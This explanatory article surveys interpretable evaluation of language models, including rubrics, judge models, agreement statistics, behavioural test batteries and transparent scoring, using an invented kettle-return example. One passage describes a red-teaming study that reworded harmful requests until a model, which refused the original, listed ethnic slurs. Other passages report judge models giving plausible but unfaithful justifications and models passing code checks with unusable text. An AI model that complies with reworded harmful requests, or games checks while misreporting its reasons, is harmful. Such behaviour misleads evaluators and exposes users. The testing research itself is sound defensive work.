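# Interpretable Evaluation Tools for Language Models and Human Review

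## What these tools are and what reviewers need from them

Interpretable evaluation tools are tests, scoring rules and review programs that show people how a language model behaved and how each score was produced, and let people correct the result. Companies build assistants on language models to answer customers, write code and look things up. Developers and outside testers test these assistants on many tasks and increasingly leave the scoring to software, often a second language model. The tools work on inputs, outputs and logs, which people can read. Studying a model's internal activations is a separate field.

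### A kettle return, scored three ways

In an invented example, a customer tells a shop's assistant that her kettle has stopped heating, five weeks after she bought it, and that she wants to send it back. The shop accepts returns of unwanted goods for 30 days and faulty goods for 90, and it pays the postage on faulty ones. The assistant apologizes, says she may return the kettle within 30 days of purchase for a refund or a replacement, and advises her to pack it well. The reply is polite, but it gives the deadline for unwanted goods, so a customer who believes it will conclude that she is a few days too late.

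The shop scores the reply with a code check, a scoring rule that runs as ordinary program code. The reply passes because it contains the word "refund" and a number followed by "days". A reviewer, the person who inspects outputs or scores and may overrule them, can read the rule, run it again and get the same result every time, but she can't learn from it whether 30 was the right number. She could tighten the rule to require "90 days", but then a correct reply that says "three months" would fail. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real case of this brittleness in which a benchmark grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

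The shop also has a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. It allots 4 points for the correct time limit, 2 for the offer of a refund or replacement, 2 for saying who pays the postage and 2 for courtesy. A judge model, which is a language model that scores or labels another model's output, fills in the rubric. This approach is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge model gives 4, 2, 0 and 2, a total of 8 out of 10, and quotes the reply beside each criterion. The 4 is a mistake, because "within 30 days" matches the rule for unwanted goods. The reviewer can find the mistake in a minute because the quotation, criterion and points are side by side. She changes the 4 to a 0 and notes "faulty goods, 90 days", which lowers the total to 4. She cannot see how the judge model arrived at 2 for courtesy, and the rubric does not explain why someone chose those weights.

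Last, the shop asks a judge model for a holistic judgement, one overall verdict on the reply. The score is again 8 out of 10, with the comment that the reply is courteous and explains the return clearly. The comment is accurate but incomplete, and it gives the reviewer no line to correct. She can replace the 8 with her own score, but the shop then has two opinions and can't tell which part of the first was wrong.

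This case shows two requirements for these tools. Another person must be able to trace how an output led to its score and reach the same number, and a person must be able to change the result for a stated reason. A tool can meet only one of these requirements. Anyone can trace how the code check reaches its score, but its rule doesn't let the reviewer act on an objection to this one reply. The reviewer can easily overrule the holistic mark, but nobody can trace how it was reached.

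Official guidance makes similar recommendations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats summary figures such as mean accuracy as insufficient on their own. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It recommends that testers keep full logs, including those of the judge model, and record the model version, prompts and scoring settings. If testers revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance also calls for the same criteria and graders for all outputs under comparison, so a team that changes its rubric partway through has to rescore the earlier replies.

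### From one score to the reason for a failure

The corrected 4 out of 10 does not explain why the assistant wrote 30. To find out, the reviewer needs the transcript, which is the full record of the run, including its prompts, replies, tool calls and tool outputs. Suppose the transcript shows that the assistant searched the shop's policy pages and opened only the one on unwanted goods. The problem is then in the search, and changing the assistant's wording would not fix it.

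A transcript may not show whether the assistant completed its task. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an assistant may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic's worked example, a refund for a frustrated customer, combines several kinds of scoring. A rubric covers empathy, a clear explanation and grounding in the policy that the assistant fetched. Code checks test whether the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit, and another check tests whether the refund went through.

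The shop can learn little about the assistant in general from one reply, so it needs a test battery. This is a set of tests, each aimed at a stated behaviour or ability, whose results the testers report separately. The shop might test for time limits, postage and angry customers. It also needs diagnostic measures, which are meant to show where and why a model fails, not only how often. For example, the assistant might answer 84 of 100 questions about returns correctly, getting 76 of 80 right on unwanted goods and 8 of 20 right on faulty goods. The breakdown shows that 12 of the 16 failures involve faulty goods, which the shop couldn't learn from the total alone.

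### Explanations that describe a score and explanations that justify it

The rubric's lines make up the total, so changing one changes the total. The comment beside the holistic mark also looks like an explanation, but the judge model wrote it after giving the mark. It may describe what led to the 8, or it may be a plausible defence of an 8 reached in some other way.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful reasons "rationalization bias". They tested for it indirectly, because nobody can list everything in a text that might have influenced a judge model. Judge models compared two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The texts stayed the same while the labels changed. The judges saw no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, or a credible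 badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, they saw the swapped labels before the true ones were revealed. A judge model that relies only on the texts should give the same ranking and similar reasons in every condition. On a dataset of 1,000 summaries, the researchers found substantial rationalization tied to the labels and badges.

One of their measures takes the cases where the verdict stayed the same after the labels were swapped and calculates how much the explanation changed. A change does not prove the explanation false, since the label may have affected how the model reached that verdict. But it does mean that a reviewer cannot read the explanation as a report on the text alone.

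Tapwal and colleagues address this by making the judge model work in a fixed order. The model first writes notes on each criterion, with passages from the source. The procedure locks these notes, and the model then scores from them and ranks last. They report that this made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable. Because the notes are now an input to the score, they are closer to the lines of a rubric. The model still converts notes to scores internally, so the reviewer can check the evidence but not how the model weighed it.

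*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for scanners, its term for code checks or judge models that search many transcripts for a stated pattern. It recommends asking for the explanation before the grade. It also recommends making scanners cite the lines they rely on, because they sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

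A true explanation can also be of little use to someone who wants a different result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails on two grounds, its assets and its ownership of a suitable home. A language model explained the denial by the assets alone. If the family fixes only that problem and applies again, it will be denied again. In cases with several possible reasons, 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason named nothing that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. These explanations concerned requests to rule systems, not scores for model outputs, but a rubric with several independent ways to fail has the same structure. A developer who hears only about the kettle reply's time limit will fix that, and the reply will still leave out the postage.

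### Measuring agreement with people

A judge model that marks thousands of replies needs checking too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Validates the Validators?* that it inherits the problems of the models it evaluates. Testers usually compare its verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same outputs, and they keep a collection of labelled outputs, called a validation set, for this purpose. Dubois and colleagues would ideally hide the automated scores from the people who label, since seeing them first may sway their verdicts. For subjective qualities such as tone, they want several people, who will often disagree.

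Suppose staff at the shop read 100 replies and call 20 of them bad. The judge model flags 18, including 12 of those 20.

| | People: bad | People: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model: flagged | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Judge model: not flagged | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the two agree, 12 plus 74 out of 100, or 86%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, 12 of 18, or 0.67. Recall is the share of bad replies that the judge model caught, 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.63, and it is low whenever either is low.

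The 86% accuracy is only six points higher than that of a judge model that never flags anything. Such a model agrees with the staff on all 80 good replies, which gives it an accuracy of 80% but a recall of zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that such lopsided sets are common in safety evaluations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. The staff call 20% of replies bad and the judge model flags 18%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would come out "bad" on 0.20 × 0.18, or 3.6% of replies, and both "good" on 0.80 × 0.82, or 65.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 69.2%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that it could have been:

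(0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge model that flags nothing, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. When verdicts are grades on an ordered scale, testers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. If a person gives a 5, a judge model's 1 is penalised sixteen times as heavily as a 4.

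Real judge models give figures close to the invented ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 of them on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which the judge model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and matched the reference verdict 84.9% of the time. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was wider for the other models, up to 41 percentage points. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, and kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 across the ten that reported them.

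Whether a kappa of 0.55 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other. By the customary labels it is "moderate", but those labels are based on their inventors' opinion. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead used the average kappa between pairs of human annotators, which was 0.801 on 1,994 items, and placed 27 of 54 judge models in its top tier on that basis. The shop's judge model would fall well short of 0.801, but agreement among the shop's staff about courtesy might too.

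An overall kappa can also obscure low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which deals with replies to users who show signs of psychosis, reports overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 between three judge models and a human consensus. Kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Seeing the kappa for each criterion helps a reviewer decide which verdicts to read herself.

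*Balanced Accuracy* argues that kappa measures consistency between two labellers, when the task is to find a judge model that is right, and that kappa can collapse when one class is rare. The kettle shop's numbers support the second point. If only 2% of replies were bad, and the judge model still caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the good ones, accuracy would rise to 92% and kappa would fall to about 0.20. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of bad and good replies that the judge model classifies correctly, would stay at 0.76. But the fall in kappa reflects a change that the reviewer would notice, because about six in seven flags would now be false alarms. The argument about consistency assumes that the human labels are correct, which is reasonable when they concern a time limit but less so when they concern courtesy.

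Recall and kappa both depend on replies that the judge model did not flag. A reviewer who reads only the 18 flagged replies can calculate precision but will miss the 8 bad replies among the other 82. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling unflagged cases as well.

### The main views

People who build these tools disagree about where reviewers should put their effort. Some write tests of named behaviours, as in CheckList, and hold that developers should test a language model one capability at a time, as engineers test software. Others want each score to follow from steps that a person could carry out and correct. Shankar and colleagues accept judge models, provided that people grade a sample of outputs and choose the automated checks that best match their grades. Anthropic, among those who favour close reading of transcripts, holds that nobody should take a score at face value until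 someone has examined the test and read some of the runs. Researchers who borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, want scores that express a model's ability relative to the difficulty of the tasks. Builders of automated audits want one model to probe another across many situations and send selected cases to people for a closer look.

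## Test batteries built from named behaviours

A reviewer can check a test most easily when it states the behaviour it covers and the expected result. She can then object to either one without knowing how the model works inside. Software engineers call this behavioural testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language models in a method called CheckList. At the time, researchers mostly judged a model by its accuracy on held-out data, examples set aside from the collection they used for training. The paper argued that such examples share the biases of the training data, so the score can be too high, and that a single figure gives developers little help in finding or fixing a fault.

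### The grid and its three types of test

CheckList starts from a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, fairness and tolerance of typing errors, and its columns are three types of test. For each cell, the tester asks how that capability could fail in the task at hand and writes one or more tests, though some cells stay empty.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. In sentiment analysis, where a program labels text as positive, negative or neutral, one such case is "The food is not poor", which should be labelled positive or neutral. The cases are deliberately simple so that they reveal shortcuts, such as treating any sentence with "poor" in it as negative, that can let a model score well on complicated text.

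An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline about flying to Cuba should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

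Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so testers can run them on text that has no recorded correct answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it where the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

Many useful test cases are minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in a single word or phrase. "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" are different questions, and a program that detects duplicates should keep them apart. Since nothing else changes, a failure suggests that the program mishandled the changed word or phrase. BERT, a research model of the period, failed 98% of such before-and-after pairs.

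Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates. The software fills a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of the words listed for each slot, so 3 negations, 4 verbs and 5 things give 60 sentences. A model may handle "didn't love" but fail on "can't say I love", which a handful of handwritten cases could miss. A language model also suggests words for the slots. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive and negative lists.

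### Failure rates and user studies from 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were then selling, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
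| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The rates come from 2019 and 2020 systems and may not hold for current models. They still show how far results on a benchmark can diverge from results on a test of a named behaviour. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark examples that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the plain sentences in which the negation came at the end.

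The contrast was even sharper in a reading-comprehension model. Given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it failed 3.2% of the time. The average error rate, about 46%, would have looked like ordinary trouble with negation.

The researchers also spent about five hours watching the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service use the method. The team already had benchmarks, in-house tests for things like negation and emojis, and a long record of customer reports. It thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help, and found many previously unknown bugs. There was no comparison group, so the team may have found some of these bugs because it spent five hours focused on testing, whatever the method.

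In a second, controlled study, eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours testing BERT on identifying duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received a list of capabilities, and six received the list and the templates. On average, the unaided group found 2.2 bugs that they thought worth fixing, the second group 5.5 and the third 6.2. Most of the gain came with the list. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the further gain in bugs was smaller than the spread within the groups. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater arrived at nearly the same totals.

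### A battery for the returns assistant

The kettle shop can build a small battery the same way around its two time limits, 30 days for unwanted goods and 90 for faulty ones. Suppose the shop's software records the assistant's decision to accept or refuse in a field beside each reply, so that a code check can read it.

For the minimum functionality test, the shop writes the template "I bought a {item} {number} weeks ago and it {fault}. Can I send it back?" It lists five items, five ages between 5 and 12 weeks, and four descriptions of the fault: "is faulty", "is defective", "has stopped working" and "won't switch on". That makes 100 cases, and the right decision is always to accept. For the invariance test, it takes 100 real messages and swaps two neighbouring letters in each. For the directional test, it takes 100 messages about unwanted goods and makes each purchase two weeks older. The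 older date may turn an acceptance into a refusal, but it must not turn a refusal into an acceptance.

| Test | Example | Expected result | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: faulty goods | "I bought a kettle 5 weeks ago and it won't switch on. Can I send it back?" | Accept | 32 of 100 | 24–42% |
| Invariance: typing errors | "kettle" becomes "ketlte" | Same decision | 4 of 100 | 2–10% |
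| Directional: older purchases | "3 weeks ago" becomes "5 weeks ago" | No change from refuse to accept | 0 of 100 | 0–4% |

The last column gives the range of true failure rates that fit the count reasonably well. With n cases, an observed failure share p and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for this range is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even a test with no failures in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

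The assistant passes 264 of 300 tests overall, or 88%, and again only the breakdown shows that most failures involve faulty goods. Because the cases come from a template, a reviewer can also group the 32 failures on faulty goods by the phrase that fills the slot. "Is faulty" accounts for 1 failure in 25 cases, "is defective" for 2, "has stopped working" for 14 and "won't switch on" for 15. Developers can then work on a specific problem. The assistant usually finds the right rule when the customer uses a word like the one in the policy, but often misses it when she describes what happened.

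The interval for the first row is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 100 cases were independent draws, when they are variations on one sentence with only four descriptions of a fault. If the author had thought only of "is faulty" and "is defective", the failure rate would have been 6%.

### Deciding whether two replies are the same

Few assistants record a clear decision alongside each reply, and even when one does, the reply may not match it, so testers have to compare free text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all since superseded. They implemented 36 relations between inputs, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and on average 18% of the tests failed.

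Where the model had to choose from fixed labels, they compared the labels directly. For free text, they used a small language model to score the similarity of the two answers and counted a score above 0.8 as "the same". People who checked the failures found that the score was often too low for answers a reader would consider equivalent. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software did not match "unknown" with another wording of the same answer. In a task about how two people are related, "son" and "successor" were both correct for Charles II and Charles I, but the software reported a contradiction.

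The opposite mistake would hurt the kettle shop more. "You can return it within 30 days" and "You can return it within 90 days" are worded almost identically, so a similarity score may well treat them as equal. It would be safer to extract and compare the facts that matter, such as the decision, the time limit and who pays the postage. A judge model can do the extraction, perhaps with a checklist of yes/no questions, but the model needs checking too.

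Replies can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. An assistant that refuses every return would pass all of the shop's invariance and directional tests. Cho and colleagues could compare consistency with correctness because their test data included correct answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model answered the original question wrongly but the relation still held. In about 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so the error was probably in the answer to the altered question. A conventional test on the original question alone would have missed these failures.

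A language model can also answer the same message differently on different occasions. Suppose the assistant accepts a certain return 90% of the time, with or without a typing error in the message. Two runs will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An invariance test that compares a single reply to each version would therefore show an 18% failure rate, even though the typing error had no effect. The tester has to run both versions several times and compare the acceptance rates.

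Repeating failed tests filters out some accidental failures. When Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, 62% failed in at least six runs and 28% failed in all ten. But a consistent failure can also come from a bad test. In the sample that people checked, 21% of genuine failures recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of failures where the alteration had damaged the question. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) accordingly calls for repeated runs alongside code checks and human adjudication when the outputs affect high-stakes work.

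### Instructions that code can verify

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for free text with features that a program can check. Instructions such as "Write at least 300 words" and "mention the word 'technique'" let the model answer freely, and a few lines of code can show whether it complied. IFEval, the best-known battery of this kind, uses 25 types of instruction. By 2025, many leading models, including some quite small ones, scored above 80% on it.

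Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 types without learning to follow instructions in general. Their battery, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. They added these instructions to 300 prompts from real users, and people checked that each instruction suited its prompt, since a rule about program code makes no sense in a request for a summary. Strict scoring uses the reply as written, while loose scoring first removes opening or closing lines and some formatting, so a polite introduction need not cause a failure.

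One of the models tested, a version of Tülu 3, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. The breakdown by instruction type is more informative than either total. The model satisfied 45.3% of counting instructions and 7.0% of those about the choice and arrangement of words.

Newer models do much better, though unevenly. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute where IFBench originated, listed scores measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, GPT-5.5 had 75.9%, and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57 points on the company's general index, but Gemini scored 77.1% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' undated page *IFBench Benchmark* lists a slightly higher top score, 83.3%.

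*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 57 prompts of the same kind to test models that reason at length before answering. Many improved with more reasoning. A few, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, forgot instructions slightly more often than counterparts that answered directly.

A code check tests only whether a reply follows the instruction. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a model can pass the check with a text that nobody could cook from. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model to pass such checks, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chat replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggest adding a measure of overall quality to the training. Because a reply can pass the check and still be poor, reviewers also have reason to read some of the replies that pass.

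### Failures that nobody thought of

One objection to test batteries is that authors only write tests for the failures they can imagine, and CheckList's own study supports this. Participants without its list of capabilities covered 3.2 of them on average, and those with the list covered 7.5. A list helps with the gaps its author has noticed, but the Microsoft team promptly proposed capabilities this one lacked, such as handling sentiment that depends on an unstated expectation.

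Later tools use a language model to widen the search. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which the model proposes tests and the person decides which are valid, sorts them into topics and steers the model towards more promising ones. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) used observations of six researchers at work to extend the tool into AdaTest++, which offers ready-made requests to the model, including a request for kinds of test the person may not have considered.

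Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three on a sentiment service and three on a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures a minute, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies. With so few people and different tasks, the comparison is weak evidence. It is more informative that the model generated 80% of the failing cases in the first task and 64% in the second, and that the six people created 27 topics of their own, of which only two overlapped. The testers evidently explored different areas, so adding testers may widen a battery as much as adding software does.

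When testers stop finding new failures, they may only have exhausted one way of searching. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) took a model that AdaTest's developers had corrected until new failures became hard to find. A different tool, CoDev, quickly found about five more categories of bug for each concept they had supposedly fixed.

Testers can also rely less on imagination by starting from what the developer has promised. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, collected 56 safety claims from the documents that accompany Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that an outsider could test 29 of them by sending prompts, but a well-known safety benchmark had a suitable prompt for only 17 of those. This procedure shows reviewers which promises nobody has tested, but it cannot reveal failures that the developer's documents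 don't cover. Automated audits, in which a model invents whole scenarios, search more widely.

### Cases that test something else

A second problem with generated cases is that many are invalid. Of the 967 failures that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, 62% were genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed too much or too little. One typing-error test changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which garbles the word too badly for a misreading to count as a genuine failure.

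Human review can reject far more of the flagged cases. Moshood and colleagues gave both models 1,836 altered versions of harmful requests and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the altered version. Automated classifiers flagged 312. Human reviewers then checked whether each altered prompt still had the harmful intent and whether the model had really complied. They confirmed 19, or 6%, so a report based on the classifiers alone would have counted about 16 times too many failures. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that this method could test.

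A reviewer might dispute some of the 19 as well. In the researchers' leading example, the original prompt asks for slurs to use against one ethnic group, and Claude Opus 4.8 refuses. The altered prompt asks which slurs "will be used" against another group, and the model lists some, with a remark about education and content moderation. The second prompt could be read as a request for information, and the claim it supposedly refutes comes from a passage about a question-answering test of bias. But the study records the claim, both prompts and the change between them, so anyone can raise this objection and recount the cases.

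Checking and writing tests by hand both take time. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an annotator produces five to seven templates an hour, covering one or two capabilities. In its system, a language model writes the templates, and several models then vote on whether each case has the right expected answer. Voting can catch mistakes, but it fails where the models share a weakness. In 2020, all three commercial sentiment services got at least 90% of the sentences with a negation at the end wrong. A vote among them would usually have overturned the correct answer and hidden the bug.

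People also disagree about expected answers, sometimes with good reason. AdaTest++ lets testers mark a case "not sure", and its users did so when they could not tell what a good answer would be, as with the question of whether an iPhone or an Android phone is better. If the kettle shop added "is broken" to its list of faults, a careful reviewer would need to mark those cases "not sure" because the customer may have dropped the kettle. Until the shop decides whether its 90 days cover dropped kettles, neither a person nor a program can score the reply.

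## Scores that a person can recompute and correct

Once the shop decides whether its 90 days cover a dropped kettle, it needs scores that follow from that decision. Some researchers hold that scoring tools should be designed so that a reviewer sees the same steps that produce the score and can repeat them or change any one of them. They don't consider an explanation that a program adds to a finished score an adequate substitute.

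### Rudin's case against explaining a score afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known statement of this position. Rudin discusses programs that predict, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many are black boxes, either because they are too complicated for anyone to follow or because a company keeps them secret. People usually try to explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether her case is among them.

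A simple model can closely match another model's scores without calculating them the same way. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a simple model of COMPAS scores that relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers that age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculated without it.

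Cynthia Rudin would replace opaque scoring tools such as COMPAS with models that are simple from the start. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin also describes point-based scoring systems, which doctors have long used. One predicts whether a person will be arrested again within three years. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for her age and one for the arrests, and two points correspond to a risk of 73.1%. If her lawyer shows that one arrest belongs to somebody else, anyone in the courtroom can recompute her score as one point and her risk as 50.0%.

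One objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* gives a hypothetical case in which a transparent model catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one catches 85%, but argues that such gaps often arise because too little work went into the transparent model. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and repairing the data.

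But her evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and arrest counts. An assistant's reply is free text, so somebody has to turn it into features before any points can be added up.

### Four principles for open scoring

*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for school exams. In a 2023 US government competition to score written answers in mathematics, several programs came close to human accuracy, but none met the criteria for interpretability. The researchers developed four principles based on what students, test developers and schools need from a score.

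An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the computation behind the score. A language model's explanation of its own score, like the comment beside the kettle reply's holistic score of 8, is not faithful.

A scorer is *grounded* if it starts from elements of the answer and the task that a person can identify and understand. Some scorers instead start from the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. A teacher could not underline anything in the answer or the task that corresponds to a similarity of 0.83.

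A *traceable* scorer must consist of separate steps, each with a defined job and specified inputs. A heat map that colours the influential words in an answer does not make the scorer traceable, because it may show that "bamboo" mattered but not what the scorer did with the word.

The last principle, *interchangeable*, requires that a person can carry out any of these steps herself and substitute her result for the program's. A confidence figure, such as "82% sure of this grade", may help a teacher decide which grades to check, but it doesn't give her a step she can carry out herself. Kim and colleagues say that heat maps and confidence figures both fall short of the last three principles.

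### How AnalyticScore turns an answer into a grade

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to show that the principles are workable. It scores answers of one to five sentences in three phases.

First, the language model GPT-4.1 reads many students' answers to one question and lists 15 short statements, called components, that are common in the answers and help tell them apart. The model is instructed to put one idea in each statement, and test developers can revise the list. The limit of 15 keeps the number of labels manageable for a person.

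Next, a language model labels each answer for each component. The label is 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the whole statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise. The model repeats the judgement until it has given the same label three times. It also writes out some reasoning, but the system discards this text and does not offer it as an explanation.

Last, the system adds up a weight for each label and compares the sum with a set of thresholds:

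sum = w(component 1, its label) + w(component 2, its label) + …

The answer gets the highest grade whose threshold the sum reaches. Ordinal logistic regression, a standard statistical method for ordered grades, sets the weights and thresholds to fit grades that people have already given to other answers.

One question in the test data asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. Suppose a student writes: "Pandas and koalas are specialists and eat only certain plants. Pythons adapt easily." With four components and invented weights, the calculation might look like this:

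| Component | Weight for label 0 / 1 / 2 | Label | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas are specialists | 0 / 0.4 / 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Pandas and koalas each eat almost only one plant | 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Pythons can adapt to many habitats | 0 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Pythons are an invasive species | 0 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | | 2.0 |

The thresholds are 0.8 for grade 1 and 1.8 for grade 2, so the student gets a 2. A reviewer notices that the answer never mentions habitats and changes the third label from 2 to 1. That component now adds 0.3, the sum falls to 1.5, and the grade drops to 1. The system can also calculate such changes in advance and show the student which label change would have led to a different grade.

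The reviewer may instead object to a weight, for example because she thinks the fourth component should earn nothing. She can see the weight, but changing it affects every student who answered the question. The weights also reproduce the habits, including any bad ones, of the people who graded the earlier answers.

An open model's explanations can also be long. *No silver bullet*, a response to Rudin's line of argument, points out that explanations read directly from an interpretable model can contain many redundant features. If a score has 15 components, a student who wants to know why she got a 1 may have to look through a dozen labels that made no difference to it.

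### Results on students' answers

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on ASAP-SAS, a public collection of US schoolchildren's answers to ten questions in science and reading. They measured AnalyticScore's agreement with the human grades using quadratic weighted kappa.

| Scorer | Average over ten questions |
|---|---|
| Two human scorers, compared with each other | 0.88 |
| Best opaque method (a fine-tuned Llama model with the rubric) | 0.78 |
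| AnalyticScore | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rubric and some graded examples | 0.63 |

On average, AnalyticScore came within 0.06 of the best opaque method. The gap was 0.04 in science and 0.09 in literature, where students can make the same point in many more ways. Both systems were further from the human scorers than from each other. AnalyticScore's lead over GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that splitting up a judgement helps, because AnalyticScore was trained on more than a thousand graded answers per question, while GPT-4.1 was given ten for each grade.

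The accuracy also depends on the model that assigns the labels. It averaged 0.58 with a small Llama model as released, and 0.71 after the researchers trained that model on 10,000 labels from a stronger one.

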